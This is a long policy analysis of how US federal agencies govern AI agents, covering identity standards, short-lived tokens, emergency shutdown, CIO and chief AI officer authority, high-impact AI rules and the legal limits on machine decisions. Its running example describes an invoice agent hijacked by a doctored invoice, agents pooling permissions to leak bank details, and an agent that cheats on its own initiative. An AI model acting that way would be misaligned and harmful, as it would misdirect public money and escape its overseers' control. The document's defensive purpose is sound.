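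*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a design in which software outside the model checks each action before a tool carries it out, and each human approval covers one specific operation. It includes a proof that the agent stays within its limits whatever the model produces, provided that the rules are correct and every action goes through the check. In tests of seven business cases on seven models, with each case repeated five times per model, agents using the main version of the paper's programming language completed 240 of 245 runs. Completion rates did not clearly differ between that version and the other methods tested, which is modest evidence that strict checks need not make an agent less useful.

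However, the proof covers only forbidden actions, and drafting a payment to the wrong company may be permitted. Lo and colleagues also exclude cases in which the rules change after an action is checked but before it takes effect. For example, the financial system might approve a payment to the printer company at 11:59 for Treasury to send the next day, and the agency might suspend the company at noon. To stop that payment, the last system in the chain would have to check again at the moment the money leaves.

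Tracking where information came from could help with the original problem. If the financial system recorded that a bank account number came from an invoice and not from the vendor register, it could reject the number. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the concept paper for NIST's project on agent identity, lists such tracking as an area to explore. Tracking is easy for a bank account number in a fixed field but much harder for a summary that a model has written from ten documents, because any sentence may depend on all of them.

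### When an agent uses other agents

The invoice agent might delegate a check of the vendor register to a research agent, which might then delegate the comparison of two company names to a third agent. The clerk who delegated the work to the invoice agent may not know that the other two agents exist.

The coalition's main rule is that authority may shrink at each step but never grow. OAuth supports this through an extension called token exchange. The invoice agent trades its token for a weaker one that only lets the research agent read the register. The third agent receives only the two names and needs no access to the register. Each new token can record the whole chain of delegation, so an auditor can trace the last action back to the clerk. The agency should also limit the length of the chain, and withdrawing the clerk's delegation should cancel every token that came from it.

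Within one agency, existing software can enforce much of this. Enforcement is harder when a sub-agent belongs to a vendor or another agency. The payments office can limit the rights it passes on, but it can't control how the outside organization then divides the work. Lo and colleagues' proof doesn't cover delegation across several computers. A proposed standard called Transaction Tokens would carry the original authority through a chain of programs, but NIST's August post describes it as work in progress.

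Agents can also combine their rights. If one agent can read bank details and another can send email, together they can leak the details, although each stays within its own limits. The Coalition for Secure AI identifies this danger, yet it also offers the option of having collaborating agents share one service account, which is hard to reconcile with its advice to eliminate shared accounts. A shared identity may be tolerable for agents that do the same low-risk work, but an auditor investigating a bad payment would again be unable to tell which agent made it.

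### Expiring credentials and emergency shutdown

Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. According to NIST's post, developers often leave such credentials unprotected in settings files and logs, and some stay valid for a long time. The agency can reduce the danger by making tokens expire quickly and by requiring proof that whoever presents a token also holds a secret key that never leaves the agent's machine. One standard for the second method is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP).

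Protections for tokens and assertions are the most settled parts of agent identity. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) set out draft recommendations for agencies and cloud providers in December 2025, and NIST (2026) finalized the guidelines in September 2026. The guidelines cover tokens in general, so an agency can apply them to agents without waiting for agent-specific rules.

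Token expiry matters most after a security failure, because many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but a canceled token may keep working until it expires. Suppose the version of the agent that releases payments has been hijacked and sends $4,200 every five seconds. It can make 120 payments, worth $504,000, if its token has ten minutes left, or 12 payments, worth $50,400, if it has one minute left. In either case, a daily cap of $20,000 would stop it after four payments.

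The coalition recommends tokens that last seconds to minutes, along with a central service that announces cancellations immediately. But with very short tokens, the agent has to keep requesting new ones and stops working if the issuing server fails. A payments office can usually accept such a failure because employees can process the invoices themselves.

In an emergency, the office should first block the agent's account in the financial system to protect the money. It can then cancel the tokens of the agent and its sub-agents, and stop the program. Stopping the program alone is not enough, because a thief could still use a copied token from elsewhere.

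*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, gives advice on emergencies of this kind. It lists shutting down unwanted activity as one step, and checking and strengthening containment before the agent resumes as another. An agency that follows these steps would therefore do more than issue its agent a new token before restarting it. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. Their definition of a "control incident" excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it could cover an agent that cheats on its own initiative but not one that obeys a doctored invoice. The payments office needs to be able to shut the agent down in both cases, especially as it may not know at first which one it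 faces.

Revoking an agent's access across organizations remains an unsolved problem. The invoice agent reads a register that another agency runs, and that agency has to learn quickly when the agent loses its access. In August 2026 the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government did not yet have a unified system across agencies for identifying agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that many of the risks come from poor management of trust, including informal lists of approved agents, manually registered keys and weak ways to revoke access. By this account, better token formats will not help much unless someone at the other agency is responsible for acting on a revocation.

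*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a more ambitious solution, a single layer that manages sessions and revokes access consistently across the protocols that agents use. This would make it simpler to cut off access in an emergency, but every organization involved would have to adopt the layer. The proposal also goes against the coalition's advice to extend existing systems. For one agency with a few agents, extending existing systems is more practical.

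### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper on how to apply identity standards to agents and invited comments until April 2. The proposed project covers agents inside organizations, where the owner has some control over both the agent and the systems it uses. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, at least initially. Possible uses include routine office work, security analysis and software development.

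Booth and colleagues list the standards NIST is considering. SPIFFE, OpenID Connect and OAuth do the jobs described above, and the project may use a newer draft of OAuth, version 2.1. Three other items on the list address different needs:

- **Model Context Protocol (MCP)** gives agents a common way to find and use outside tools and data. It relies on OAuth to control access.
- **System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)** automates creating, updating and removing accounts across several systems. It could help an agency close an agent's accounts everywhere at once.
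- **Next Generation Access Control (NGAC)** bases decisions on attributes of users, data and policies, and can update a policy when an event occurs.

The concept paper is mostly a list of questions, some of them basic. They include what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions a task will need. The last question is manageable for the invoice agent, whose five rights fit a narrow job, but much harder for the State Department, whose employees will build their own agents for work that nobody has listed in advance. Those agents will keep failing or requesting more rights if they get too few, but giving them enough for every possible task would defeat most of the purpose of least privilege.

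Booth and colleagues also ask how to handle data that becomes more sensitive when an agent combines it. A clerk may be allowed to see each of 500 vendors' entries but not a file containing all their bank details, which would be far more useful to a thief. A policy check applied to one entry at a time would allow all 500 requests.

The coalition suggests stating the purpose of an agent's action in the token, for example as "process_invoice", so that a policy can allow some purposes and block others. This works if the clerk's request or a fixed program sets the purpose. If the model sets it, a hijacked agent can label a theft as invoice processing.

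*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. In one of them, Spruce Systems (2026), an identity technology company, proposed giving each agent an enclosed working environment that has an identity and a set of capabilities attached. The environment would provide a place to review the agent's actions, with less friction than asking for permission at each interaction. This approach would suit an agent that does one job repeatedly, but the environment's capabilities would need to be limited as carefully as an account's.

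NIST's online resource hub includes a summary of the comments, according to the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST's August post also draws on the comments and groups the weak practices under five headings: sharing credentials, using credentials that last too long, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. NIST says that identity systems have had these problems for decades, and that existing standards already allow short-lived credentials with narrow access.

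Responses to a separate NIST request, about the security of agents in general, were similar. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) reports wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Many respondents to such requests sell security products, so their agreement is weak evidence that the adapted principles will work. It does suggest that agencies should not wait for new standards before taking basic precautions.

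The new standards are still some way off. In October, NIST published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), and in November Galluzzo still described the demonstration project as a planned one. Its main product will be a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial technology, which agencies will not have to follow. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth. Participants were still discussing delegation and how to trace what agents do.

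South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* includes two more cases that could soon arise with the invoice agent. One is an agent that acts for several users at once. If three clerks share the agent and it learns a vendor's bank details while working for one, it may reveal them to another who has no right to see them. The other is work that continues after the user has left. If a clerk delegates a batch of invoices on Friday and moves to another office on Monday, the agency has to decide whether the agent still has anyone's authority to finish the drafts.

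## What the CIO and the chief AI officer can approve, refuse and waive

A clerk can delegate work to the invoice agent only if someone senior has allowed the payments office to have one. In a large civilian agency, the CIO usually approves the purchase, the authorizing official accepts the security risk, and the chief AI officer oversees extra safeguards if the agent's work counts as high-impact. But an agent that employees build themselves, or that a vendor adds to existing software, may start work without a new decision from any of these officials.

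### What Congress gave the CIO

The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 requires the CIOs of major agencies to monitor and evaluate IT programs and to advise the agency head on whether to continue, modify or end each one, but the agency head makes the decision.

Under the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA), which Congress passed in December 2014, 24 major agencies may not sign an IT contract unless their CIO has reviewed and approved it, with some exceptions for the Defense Department. OMB reminded agencies of this requirement in March 2026. The CIO can let a direct subordinate approve smaller contracts. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, the act was also an opportunity to strengthen CIOs' authority over IT budgets. If the payments office wants to buy an invoice agent, the CIO can therefore block the contract, and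 can also object when the agency plans next year's spending.

Under FISMA, the CIO uses authority delegated by the agency head to appoint a senior information security officer, maintain a security program for the whole agency and oversee the training of staff with major security duties. The CIO could use the same authority to forbid AI agents anywhere in the agency from sharing accounts, whether or not a contract was involved.

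CIOs have often had less authority in practice than on paper. GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2018) found that none of the 24 agencies had policies that fully addressed the CIO's legal role. In February 2026 Greg Barbaccia, then the federal CIO, promised agency CIOs "ultimate decision-making authority" over IT purchases, according to Federal News Network's *OMB seeks to once again empower agency CIOs* (2026). OMB's March memorandum only restated the existing veto and required six monthly reports on the contracts that CIOs approved. The reports included contracts approved by a CIO's subordinate only if those contracts supported online services for the public, so OMB would probably not have heard about an invoice agent that a subordinate approved.

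Greg Barbaccia, the federal CIO, was due to leave at the end of August, DiMolfetta reported in *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August* (2026). The federal CIO's own powers are also unclear. GAO suggested in 2022 that Congress define them, but as of February 2026 it had identified no law that did so. Bills introduced in 2023 would have created the title without specifying any authority.

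More recent audits suggest that some CIOs do not keep close track of the projects they oversee. In October 2026, GAO's *IT Dashboard* compared CIOs' published risk ratings for 53 IT investments with the projects' own risk documents. GAO agreed with the CIO in 27 cases, found more risk in 24, and found less in two. Agencies had not updated 21 of the ratings on time. GAO examined only selected investments, so these figures do not describe the whole government. An invoice agent would probably be too small to get its own rating, but its risk could change much faster than a typical IT project's, for example when the vendor replaces the model.

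OMB is supposed to check on the CIOs, but it has stopped the yearly reviews of agencies' IT that the law requires, citing a lack of resources, according to MeriTalk's report on another GAO study. GAO has also found that none of the 24 agencies fully met FITARA's requirements for managing their IT as a whole.

### Buying an agent and accepting its risk

Even with an approved contract, an agency cannot switch on an AI agent until the authorizing official grants an authorization to operate (ATO). If the CIO approves the purchase in February and the authorizing official refuses the ATO in June, the agency will have paid for software it cannot use.

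| Official | What the official can approve or refuse | Where the power comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIO | IT contracts and agency-wide security rules | Statute |
| Authorizing official | The operation of a particular system | OMB policy and NIST's procedures |
| Official who accepts the AI risk | A particular high-impact use of AI | OMB memorandum M-25-21 |
| Chief AI officer | Pilots of high-impact AI, and waivers of its safeguards | OMB memorandum M-25-21 |

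One person can hold several of these positions. At CMS, the CIO also signs ATOs, and OMB lets an agency head name the CIO as chief AI officer if the CIO has significant expertise in AI. Combining the jobs saves time and avoids contradictory decisions, but it removes a check, because a CIO who has promoted an expensive agent for a year may find it hard to refuse the ATO.

The chief AI officer cannot overrule other officials, because M-25-21 leaves their existing powers in place. A waiver from the chief AI officer would let the payments office skip an AI safeguard, but it would not replace a missing authorization to operate (ATO) or make an unlawful payment lawful.

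### The test for high-impact AI

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) has no separate rules for agents. Its definition of AI covers fully autonomous systems but excludes robotic process automation, so an agency that replaces a scripted bot with an agent may bring the same task under the memorandum.

Extra safeguards apply only to high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of these:

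- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

OMB also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, decisions on benefits, and hiring. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can reverse the decision at any time.

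The invoice agent probably falls outside the definition in all three versions. A vendor may have a legal right to its $4,200, but paying for printer repairs does not fit well under any of the six headings. The result would be different if the agency used a similar agent to decide disability benefit claims.

| Version | Is the output a principal basis for the decision? | Printer invoice | Disability claim |
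| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It recommends | Yes, if employees simply follow the advice | Probably not high-impact | Presumed high-impact, unless an official really decides independently |
| It prepares | Yes, if employees approve drafts without checking them | Probably not high-impact | Presumed high-impact, unless an official really decides independently |
| It releases | Yes | Probably not high-impact | High-impact |

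The test therefore depends heavily on whose interests are at stake and very little on what the agent can do by itself. An invoice agent that could release millions of dollars in false payments might need none of the extra safeguards, while an agent that only advises on disability claims might need all of them. This makes sense for a rule meant to protect the public, but an agency cannot treat "not high-impact" as "safe". The agency could still apply the safeguards to the invoice agent voluntarily. A vendor might also have a stronger case if the agent labeled it a fraud and the agency then barred it from future contracts.

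### Seven safeguards and how to avoid them

M-25-21 requires at least these practices for high-impact AI.

| Safeguard | What the agency must do | Example for a disability benefits agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before use | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce risks | Run the agent on old claims that staff decided correctly |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights; get an independent review and a signature accepting the risk | Have someone outside the project check whether the agent treats some disabilities unfairly |
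| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the system or its use | Compare denial rates before and after a model update |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage its risks | Show staff the mistakes the agent makes most often |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable | Let a supervisor stop all denials at once |
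| Appeals | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Let a claimant ask an employee to reconsider |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Let claimants report a confusing letter |

An agency that rents a model can meet the testing requirement by sending the model questions and checking its answers, without access to its internals. Several of the other requirements give the agency wide discretion through phrases such as "when practicable". None of the seven requirements specifically limits an agent's accounts or tools, so the agency has to rely on its security controls to limit them.

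Agencies had until April 3, 2026, a year after OMB issued the memorandum, to document these practices for high-impact uses. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using that AI function. The chief AI officer controls the two exceptions.

A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People who interact with the AI should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. OMB set no maximum number of people or months. A small chatbot pilot may do little harm, but a small pilot of an agent that decides benefits claims could wrongly deny money to 50 people.

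The chief AI officer can also waive one or more safeguards for a particular AI application. To do so, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system and its context, that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would obstruct essential agency work too severely. After a hurricane, for example, a chief AI officer might let an agency start using AI to process emergency claims before the independent review was finished. The officer cannot delegate the power to waive, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows.

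An agency has less need of a waiver if it can show that the AI is not a principal basis for the decision.

### OPM's reading of "principal basis"

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, took that approach in August 2026. M-25-21 lists hiring and pre-employment screening among the uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. But according to OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), AI that screens résumés, scores applicants or recommends rejecting them typically need not count as high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and makes the decision. OPM wrote this guidance in consultation with OMB, but it is not an official OMB determination, and each agency remains responsible for its own determinations.

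OPM expects the official to do more than sign the decision. The official must look at the whole application, justify the decision from it, and be able to reach the same result without the AI's summary. The use becomes high-impact again if the official merely repeats the AI's reasons for rejecting someone, or if the AI produces a score that nobody can trace to the hiring criteria and the applicant's answers.

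In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's CIO, Adam Starr, argues that agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. An employee who tries AI risks being accused of misusing it, while other parts of the agency get most of the benefit. In Starr's example, AI highlights the relevant lines of a résumé, but the job requirements and the résumé still determine the outcome.

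Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to how they treat tools that evaluate applicants. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), Anex-Ries points out that a tool can have "a really significant impact" on an outcome without deciding it, and that the agency may then apply none of the required safeguards. Several agencies had used similar reasoning in their latest AI inventories. Both Anex-Ries and OPM note that calling a use high-impact does not forbid it.

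OPM's reading has some support in OMB's text. A footnote to M-25-21 allows AI to be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without being a principal basis for the decision. If any influence were enough to make a use high-impact, the word "principal" would mean little. But OPM's reading helps least where AI would save the most work. If a job attracts 400 applicants and an official reads every application properly, the AI saves some time by pointing to the right passages. Reading only the summaries would save far more time, but the agency would then have to treat the use as high-impact by OPM's own standard.

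Staff shortages make the second outcome more likely. An Agriculture Department IT official said cuts made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026).

An agency also needs evidence that its officials are really reviewing the applications, and it would skip the testing and monitoring that are a good source of that evidence. OPM partly fills this gap by telling agencies to check the AI's accuracy on samples, keep each hiring action auditable, and reconsider their decision if an audit shows that the review isn't working. These conditions would be more convincing if someone outside the hiring office had to check that agencies met them.

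OPM's argument offers little support for agents that act alone. An official can review and adopt a draft rejection, but if an agent sends the rejection by itself, no independent human judgment justifies the decision. The agency would then have to apply the safeguards or get a waiver.

### What the inventory and later guidance leave out

M-25-21 requires most civilian agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year, send the list to OMB and publish a version of it. For 2025, 56 agencies reported more than double the 1,757 uses reported a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

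The 2025 form is poorly suited to finding agents. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* sets out every field, including each system's purpose, outputs, vendor and stage of development, and whether it has an ATO. No field records which accounts a system uses, which tools it can call or what it can do without approval. A multiple-choice question headed "AI Classification" might separate agents from other AI, but the instructions do not list its options. The payments office could describe the output of all three versions of the invoice agent as "invoice processing", so a reader would not learn which version can send money.

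Agencies may also report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, without listing each system. These include sorting email, managing help-desk tickets and booking travel, all of which an agent could do. OMB allows this because a separate entry for every word processor with an AI feature would make the inventory useless. But an agent that spends public money on a plane ticket could be reported on the same line as a program that only suggests flights. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory, so the Defense Logistics Agency's nearly 200 agents do not appear in it.

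OMB has added little about agents since then. None of the memoranda OMB had listed by July 2026 mentions AI agents in its title, though one with a general title, such as the May memorandum on logging, can still apply to them. GAO found that, as of January 2026, OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified in agencies' use of AI. In May, CISA issued advisory joint guidance, which the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026) called the first federal document dedicated to agents' cybersecurity risks.

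President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave CISA 30 days to release directives that speed up the cyber defense of civilian federal systems and expand AI-enabled defensive tools. A binding directive could force a CIO to repair or disconnect the system an agent runs in. But the order does not require anyone to approve agents, and it gives CIOs and chief AI officers no new powers. It mentions AI agents only in a section on crime, which directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

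The order also created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to the most capable models. Those tests could help an agency choose a safer model, but only if the payments office were allowed to see the results. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work.

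### Agents that nobody separately approves

Suppose the payments office has a platform for employee-built agents like the one the State Department plans. The agency has already bought and authorized the platform. A clerk uses it to build an agent that emails vendors about missing paperwork. FITARA requires no new approval because there is no new contract. The platform's ATO may also cover the agent. If the task is clearly not high-impact, nobody has to send the chief AI officer a written determination, and the inventory might not list the agent separately.

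A chief AI officer could require employees to register every agent, but could hardly review thousands of them. More practically, the CIO could limit what any employee-built agent can reach on the platform and require a separate review for anything more. The clerk could then build an agent that drafts emails but would need approval for one that sends them.

Vendors can create the same problem. A CIO may have approved an email program three years ago, before its vendor added an agent that answers messages. The CIO may not be able to refuse the contract until it comes up for renewal. OMB's purchasing rules require notice of new AI features under recent contracts, and the authorizing official can treat the new agent as a significant change. M-25-21 and the inventory also cover AI inside other software. The agency therefore has enough authority to stop the agent, but someone has to notice the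 vendor's announcement and act on it. Oversight would be less likely to fail if the agency kept new AI features switched off until someone approved them.

It is harder to tell who has authority over an AI feature when agencies share a system. OPM plans to add more AI features to USA Staffing and other hiring tools that agencies across the government use. OPM controls the software, and the agencies that use it can't change the model. But each agency has to decide whether its own use is high-impact, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same feature.

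The invoice agent has a similar problem with the vendor register, which another agency runs. The payments office's CIO cannot veto a change to the register. The other agency can cut off access to the data, but its CIO cannot decide how the invoice agent uses it. A council of chief AI officers, led by OMB, coordinates policy across the government, but M-25-21 does not give it the power to settle a dispute between the two agencies. They would need to agree in writing who tests changes and who can stop the agent.

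### How well existing offices fit agents

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, examined whether public bodies are organized to oversee agents. They reviewed the research literature and interviewed six German officials (three federal, two state and one municipal). The literature suggested that oversight needs coordination between departments, the ability to see what agents are doing, evaluation, security and auditing.

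The interviewees described separate offices for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, often with the power to veto a project. These offices usually got involved when there was a specific trigger, such as a new project or a new type of data, and did not continuously oversee systems they had approved. Relations with project teams were often adversarial, and some teams scaled back their plans before showing them to the offices. Only one interviewee knew of an AI-specific body with formal authority in their organization.

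Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents make these existing problems worse. An agent may act far too often for its users to consult a separate office about each event, and it may connect departments that rarely work together. Schmitz and colleagues propose coordinating oversight centrally while leaving much of the daily work to the departments that use the agents. Technical staff and subject experts would get separate monitoring tools, and the tools for non-technical staff would use the language of their work. The design should also assume that old systems will hide some of what an agent does, so people need a way to take over when automated oversight is not enough.

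Six interviews cannot show how common these problems are, even in Germany. All six officials had taken a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so they may know and care more about the subject than most of their colleagues. The study is more useful as a list of problems to check for in other countries' offices.

US agencies already have some of the central coordination it recommends. M-25-21 requires each major agency to have an AI governance board chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. The board must include people from offices such as IT, budget, privacy and civil rights. The memorandum also tells agencies to let trained officials accept AI risks at "the lowest appropriate level", which is close to what Schmitz and colleagues propose.

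Continuous oversight is less developed. FITARA gives the CIO a decision when the agency signs a contract, and many ATOs still work as occasional approvals. M-25-21 requires ongoing monitoring for high-impact AI, but the invoice agent probably does not fall in that category. In the payments office, much of the daily checking would fall to the clerks. They know what a suspicious invoice looks like, but they would need time and training to oversee an agent on top of their own work. The German officials said staff outside digital units already had heavy workloads and saw supervising imperfect software as one more burden.

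## Which decisions the law reserves to a human official

Even if the payments office buys the invoice agent properly, secures its account and gets its system authorized, the agent may have no legal power to pay the printer company. Those steps determine whether the software may run, but other law determines whether its output can count as a government decision. Congress gives most powers to particular officials. People who lose a benefit are generally entitled to reasons and a chance to object, and a federal payment needs the signature of an employee who is personally liable for it. Much of this law assumes a human decision-maker without expressly requiring one.

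### Passing power down and passing it out

Congress often gives a power to a single officer, such as a department's secretary, who cannot decide every case alone. Officers therefore delegate to subordinates unless a statute prevents it. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court kept wiretap evidence out of a drug case because the attorney general's executive assistant had approved the wiretap application. Congress had reserved that approval to the attorney general or a specially designated assistant attorney general.

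Courts are much warier when an agency passes power to an outsider. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). A 1996 law required the commission to decide which network parts established telephone companies had to share with new competitors, considering whether a competitor would be "impaired" without them. For some equipment, the commission set a provisional national rule and let state regulators make exceptions. The states had almost unlimited freedom to define the local market. A company that objected to a state's decision could ask the commission for a ruling but was not guaranteed one.

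The court struck the arrangement down. An officer may delegate a decision to a subordinate unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise, but an agency needs affirmative evidence of authority to delegate one to an outsider. The court reasoned that the agency clearly remains accountable when a subordinate decides, but that lines of accountability "may blur" when an outsider does, and that the outsider may pursue different goals. *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (Stephenson, 2023) credits the opinion with bringing order to what had looked like "doctrinal chaos".

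Outsiders may still collect facts for an agency or advise it, and the agency can make its approval depend on a related local decision, as when a federal seashore required drivers to get a nearby town's permit first. But the agency may not "rubber-stamp" their advice, and a vague claim to have the final word does not make an unlawful delegation valid.

### A tool or a delegate

The simplest view is that an AI agent is a tool. It is neither a subordinate official nor a legal person outside the government. On this view, the head of the payments office makes every decision the agent produces, much as a clerk who uses a calculator is responsible for the total, and the law of delegation does not apply.

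The tool view works well for a scripted bot, because an official can read each rule before adopting it. It works less well for an agent, because no official chose the considerations behind a particular result and an outside company trained the model that weighed them. Both of the court's worries about outsiders therefore apply. Supporters can answer that agencies already rely on laboratory tests and economic models that few officials could reproduce. But an official usually decides what to do about a test result, whereas an agent can make that decision itself.

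How much the official decides probably matters more than the label. An agent that recommends paying an invoice resembles the advisers the D.C. Circuit allowed. If an agent denies disability claims and an official looks only at the appeals, the agent resembles the state regulators whose decisions the commission might never have reviewed. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this. Until it does, an agency would be safer finding permission in a statute before letting an agent make final decisions that call for judgment.

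*Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over stockyard charges, suggests how much help an official can accept. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official had to consider the evidence, but it allowed subordinates to sift and analyze the evidence first. An agent could plausibly do that sifting. In 1941, however, the Court said in the same dispute that courts should not normally question officials about how they reached a decision. A claimant who suspects that an official merely signed an agent's draft may therefore find it hard to prove.

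### Work that only federal employees may do

Federal law also limits what work agencies may assign to contractors. A 1998 statute defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The definition covers binding the United States by contract or order and ultimate control over federal spending. It normally excludes gathering information and giving advice. A 2011 policy letter from OMB's procurement office treats the control of public funds as inherently governmental but exempts "routine voucher and invoice examination".

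A contractor may therefore check the printer company's invoice but may not have ultimate control over the money. The same limit suits the invoice agent, although the rule concerns contractors and does not mention software. Read literally, a requirement that federal employees perform a function excludes software as well as companies. But Congress was choosing between public employees and private firms, and an agency that uses software, such as a spreadsheet, is not hiring a contractor.

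The rule matters most when a vendor sells a complete service. If a company's agent decides which invoices the agency will pay, the company is controlling public money through its software. It would be odd if the company could do through an agent what its own staff may not. How the rule applies is less clear when the agency rents only the model and sets the agent's task and limits.

### The Appointments Clause

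The Constitution's Appointments Clause determines who may appoint federal officers. The president appoints the most senior ones with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint "inferior" officers. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission's administrative law judges were officers because they held continuing positions and exercised significant authority, such as taking testimony and ruling on evidence. Commission staff had chosen them, so Lucia was entitled to a new hearing before a properly appointed official.

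Nobody can appoint a program to an office, so one reading of the clause is that an agent with as much authority as those judges would be acting unlawfully. Another is that the clause does not cover software, which holds no position, and that a court should ask only whether a properly appointed officer made the decision. The second reading fits the text better, but it would give agencies an easy way around the clause if they could replace a judge with software and point to an officer who never looked at the case.

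*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) suggests a limit on what an agency can delegate to an AI agent. The Supreme Court held that the head of the patent office must be able to review decisions by its administrative patent judges, because only a senior officer may make a final decision for the executive branch. An agency whose AI agent issued final rulings that no officer could review would invite a similar challenge. The invoice agent is well within this limit, because the clerks who examine invoices are ordinary employees, not officers.

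### The case that machine decisions fit existing law

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) makes the best-known argument that agencies can lawfully let machines decide. It examines machine learning under several legal doctrines, including delegation, due process, equal protection and giving reasons. Coglianese and Lehr argue that because someone has to tell a learning algorithm what to optimize, its instructions can be more precise than those Congress gives an agency. They also argue that an algorithm has no business interests of its own, so one of the main objections to giving public power to private companies doesn't apply to it. In their view, an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than staff serves one of the purposes of due process, and an agency can justify using it by explaining its goal and publishing test results, as agencies do for other technical instruments.

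Coglianese (2021) argues in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that algorithms may prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" than the present system because of their mathematical properties. But in an essay summarizing their article, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) said that agencies should still keep ways for officials "to engage empathically with the public".

Coglianese and Lehr are most persuasive when they compare algorithms with human officials. Two officials can reach different conclusions about the same disability claim, and a system that treated similar claims alike would be an improvement. Their point about precise instructions is much weaker for today's agents. Coglianese and Lehr had in mind an algorithm trained for one task, with a goal that officials had expressed mathematically. The invoice agent runs on a model that a company trained for many purposes. Officials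 instruct it in ordinary English, and a stranger's invoice may change what it does.

The law professor Danielle Citron set out the main objections in *Technological Due Process* (2008), which argues that automation undermines the procedures for both making rules and deciding individual cases. A programmer who translates a policy into code may change it without the public notice that a new rule normally requires. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's public benefits system. Someone who loses benefits because of such a rule may be unable to contest the loss if the system kept no record of how it reached the result, and a hearing officer may trust the computer anyway.

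Citron replies to the argument from accuracy that a high average does not help a person whose case was decided wrongly. Due process gives that person a way to prove the error. Citron would require systems to keep audit trails and hearing officers to explain in detail how far they relied on a computer's decision. Hidden rules may be a worse problem in an AI agent than they were in Colorado, because an expert could find the 900 mistakes there by comparing the code with the policy, but nobody can read a language model's rules that way.

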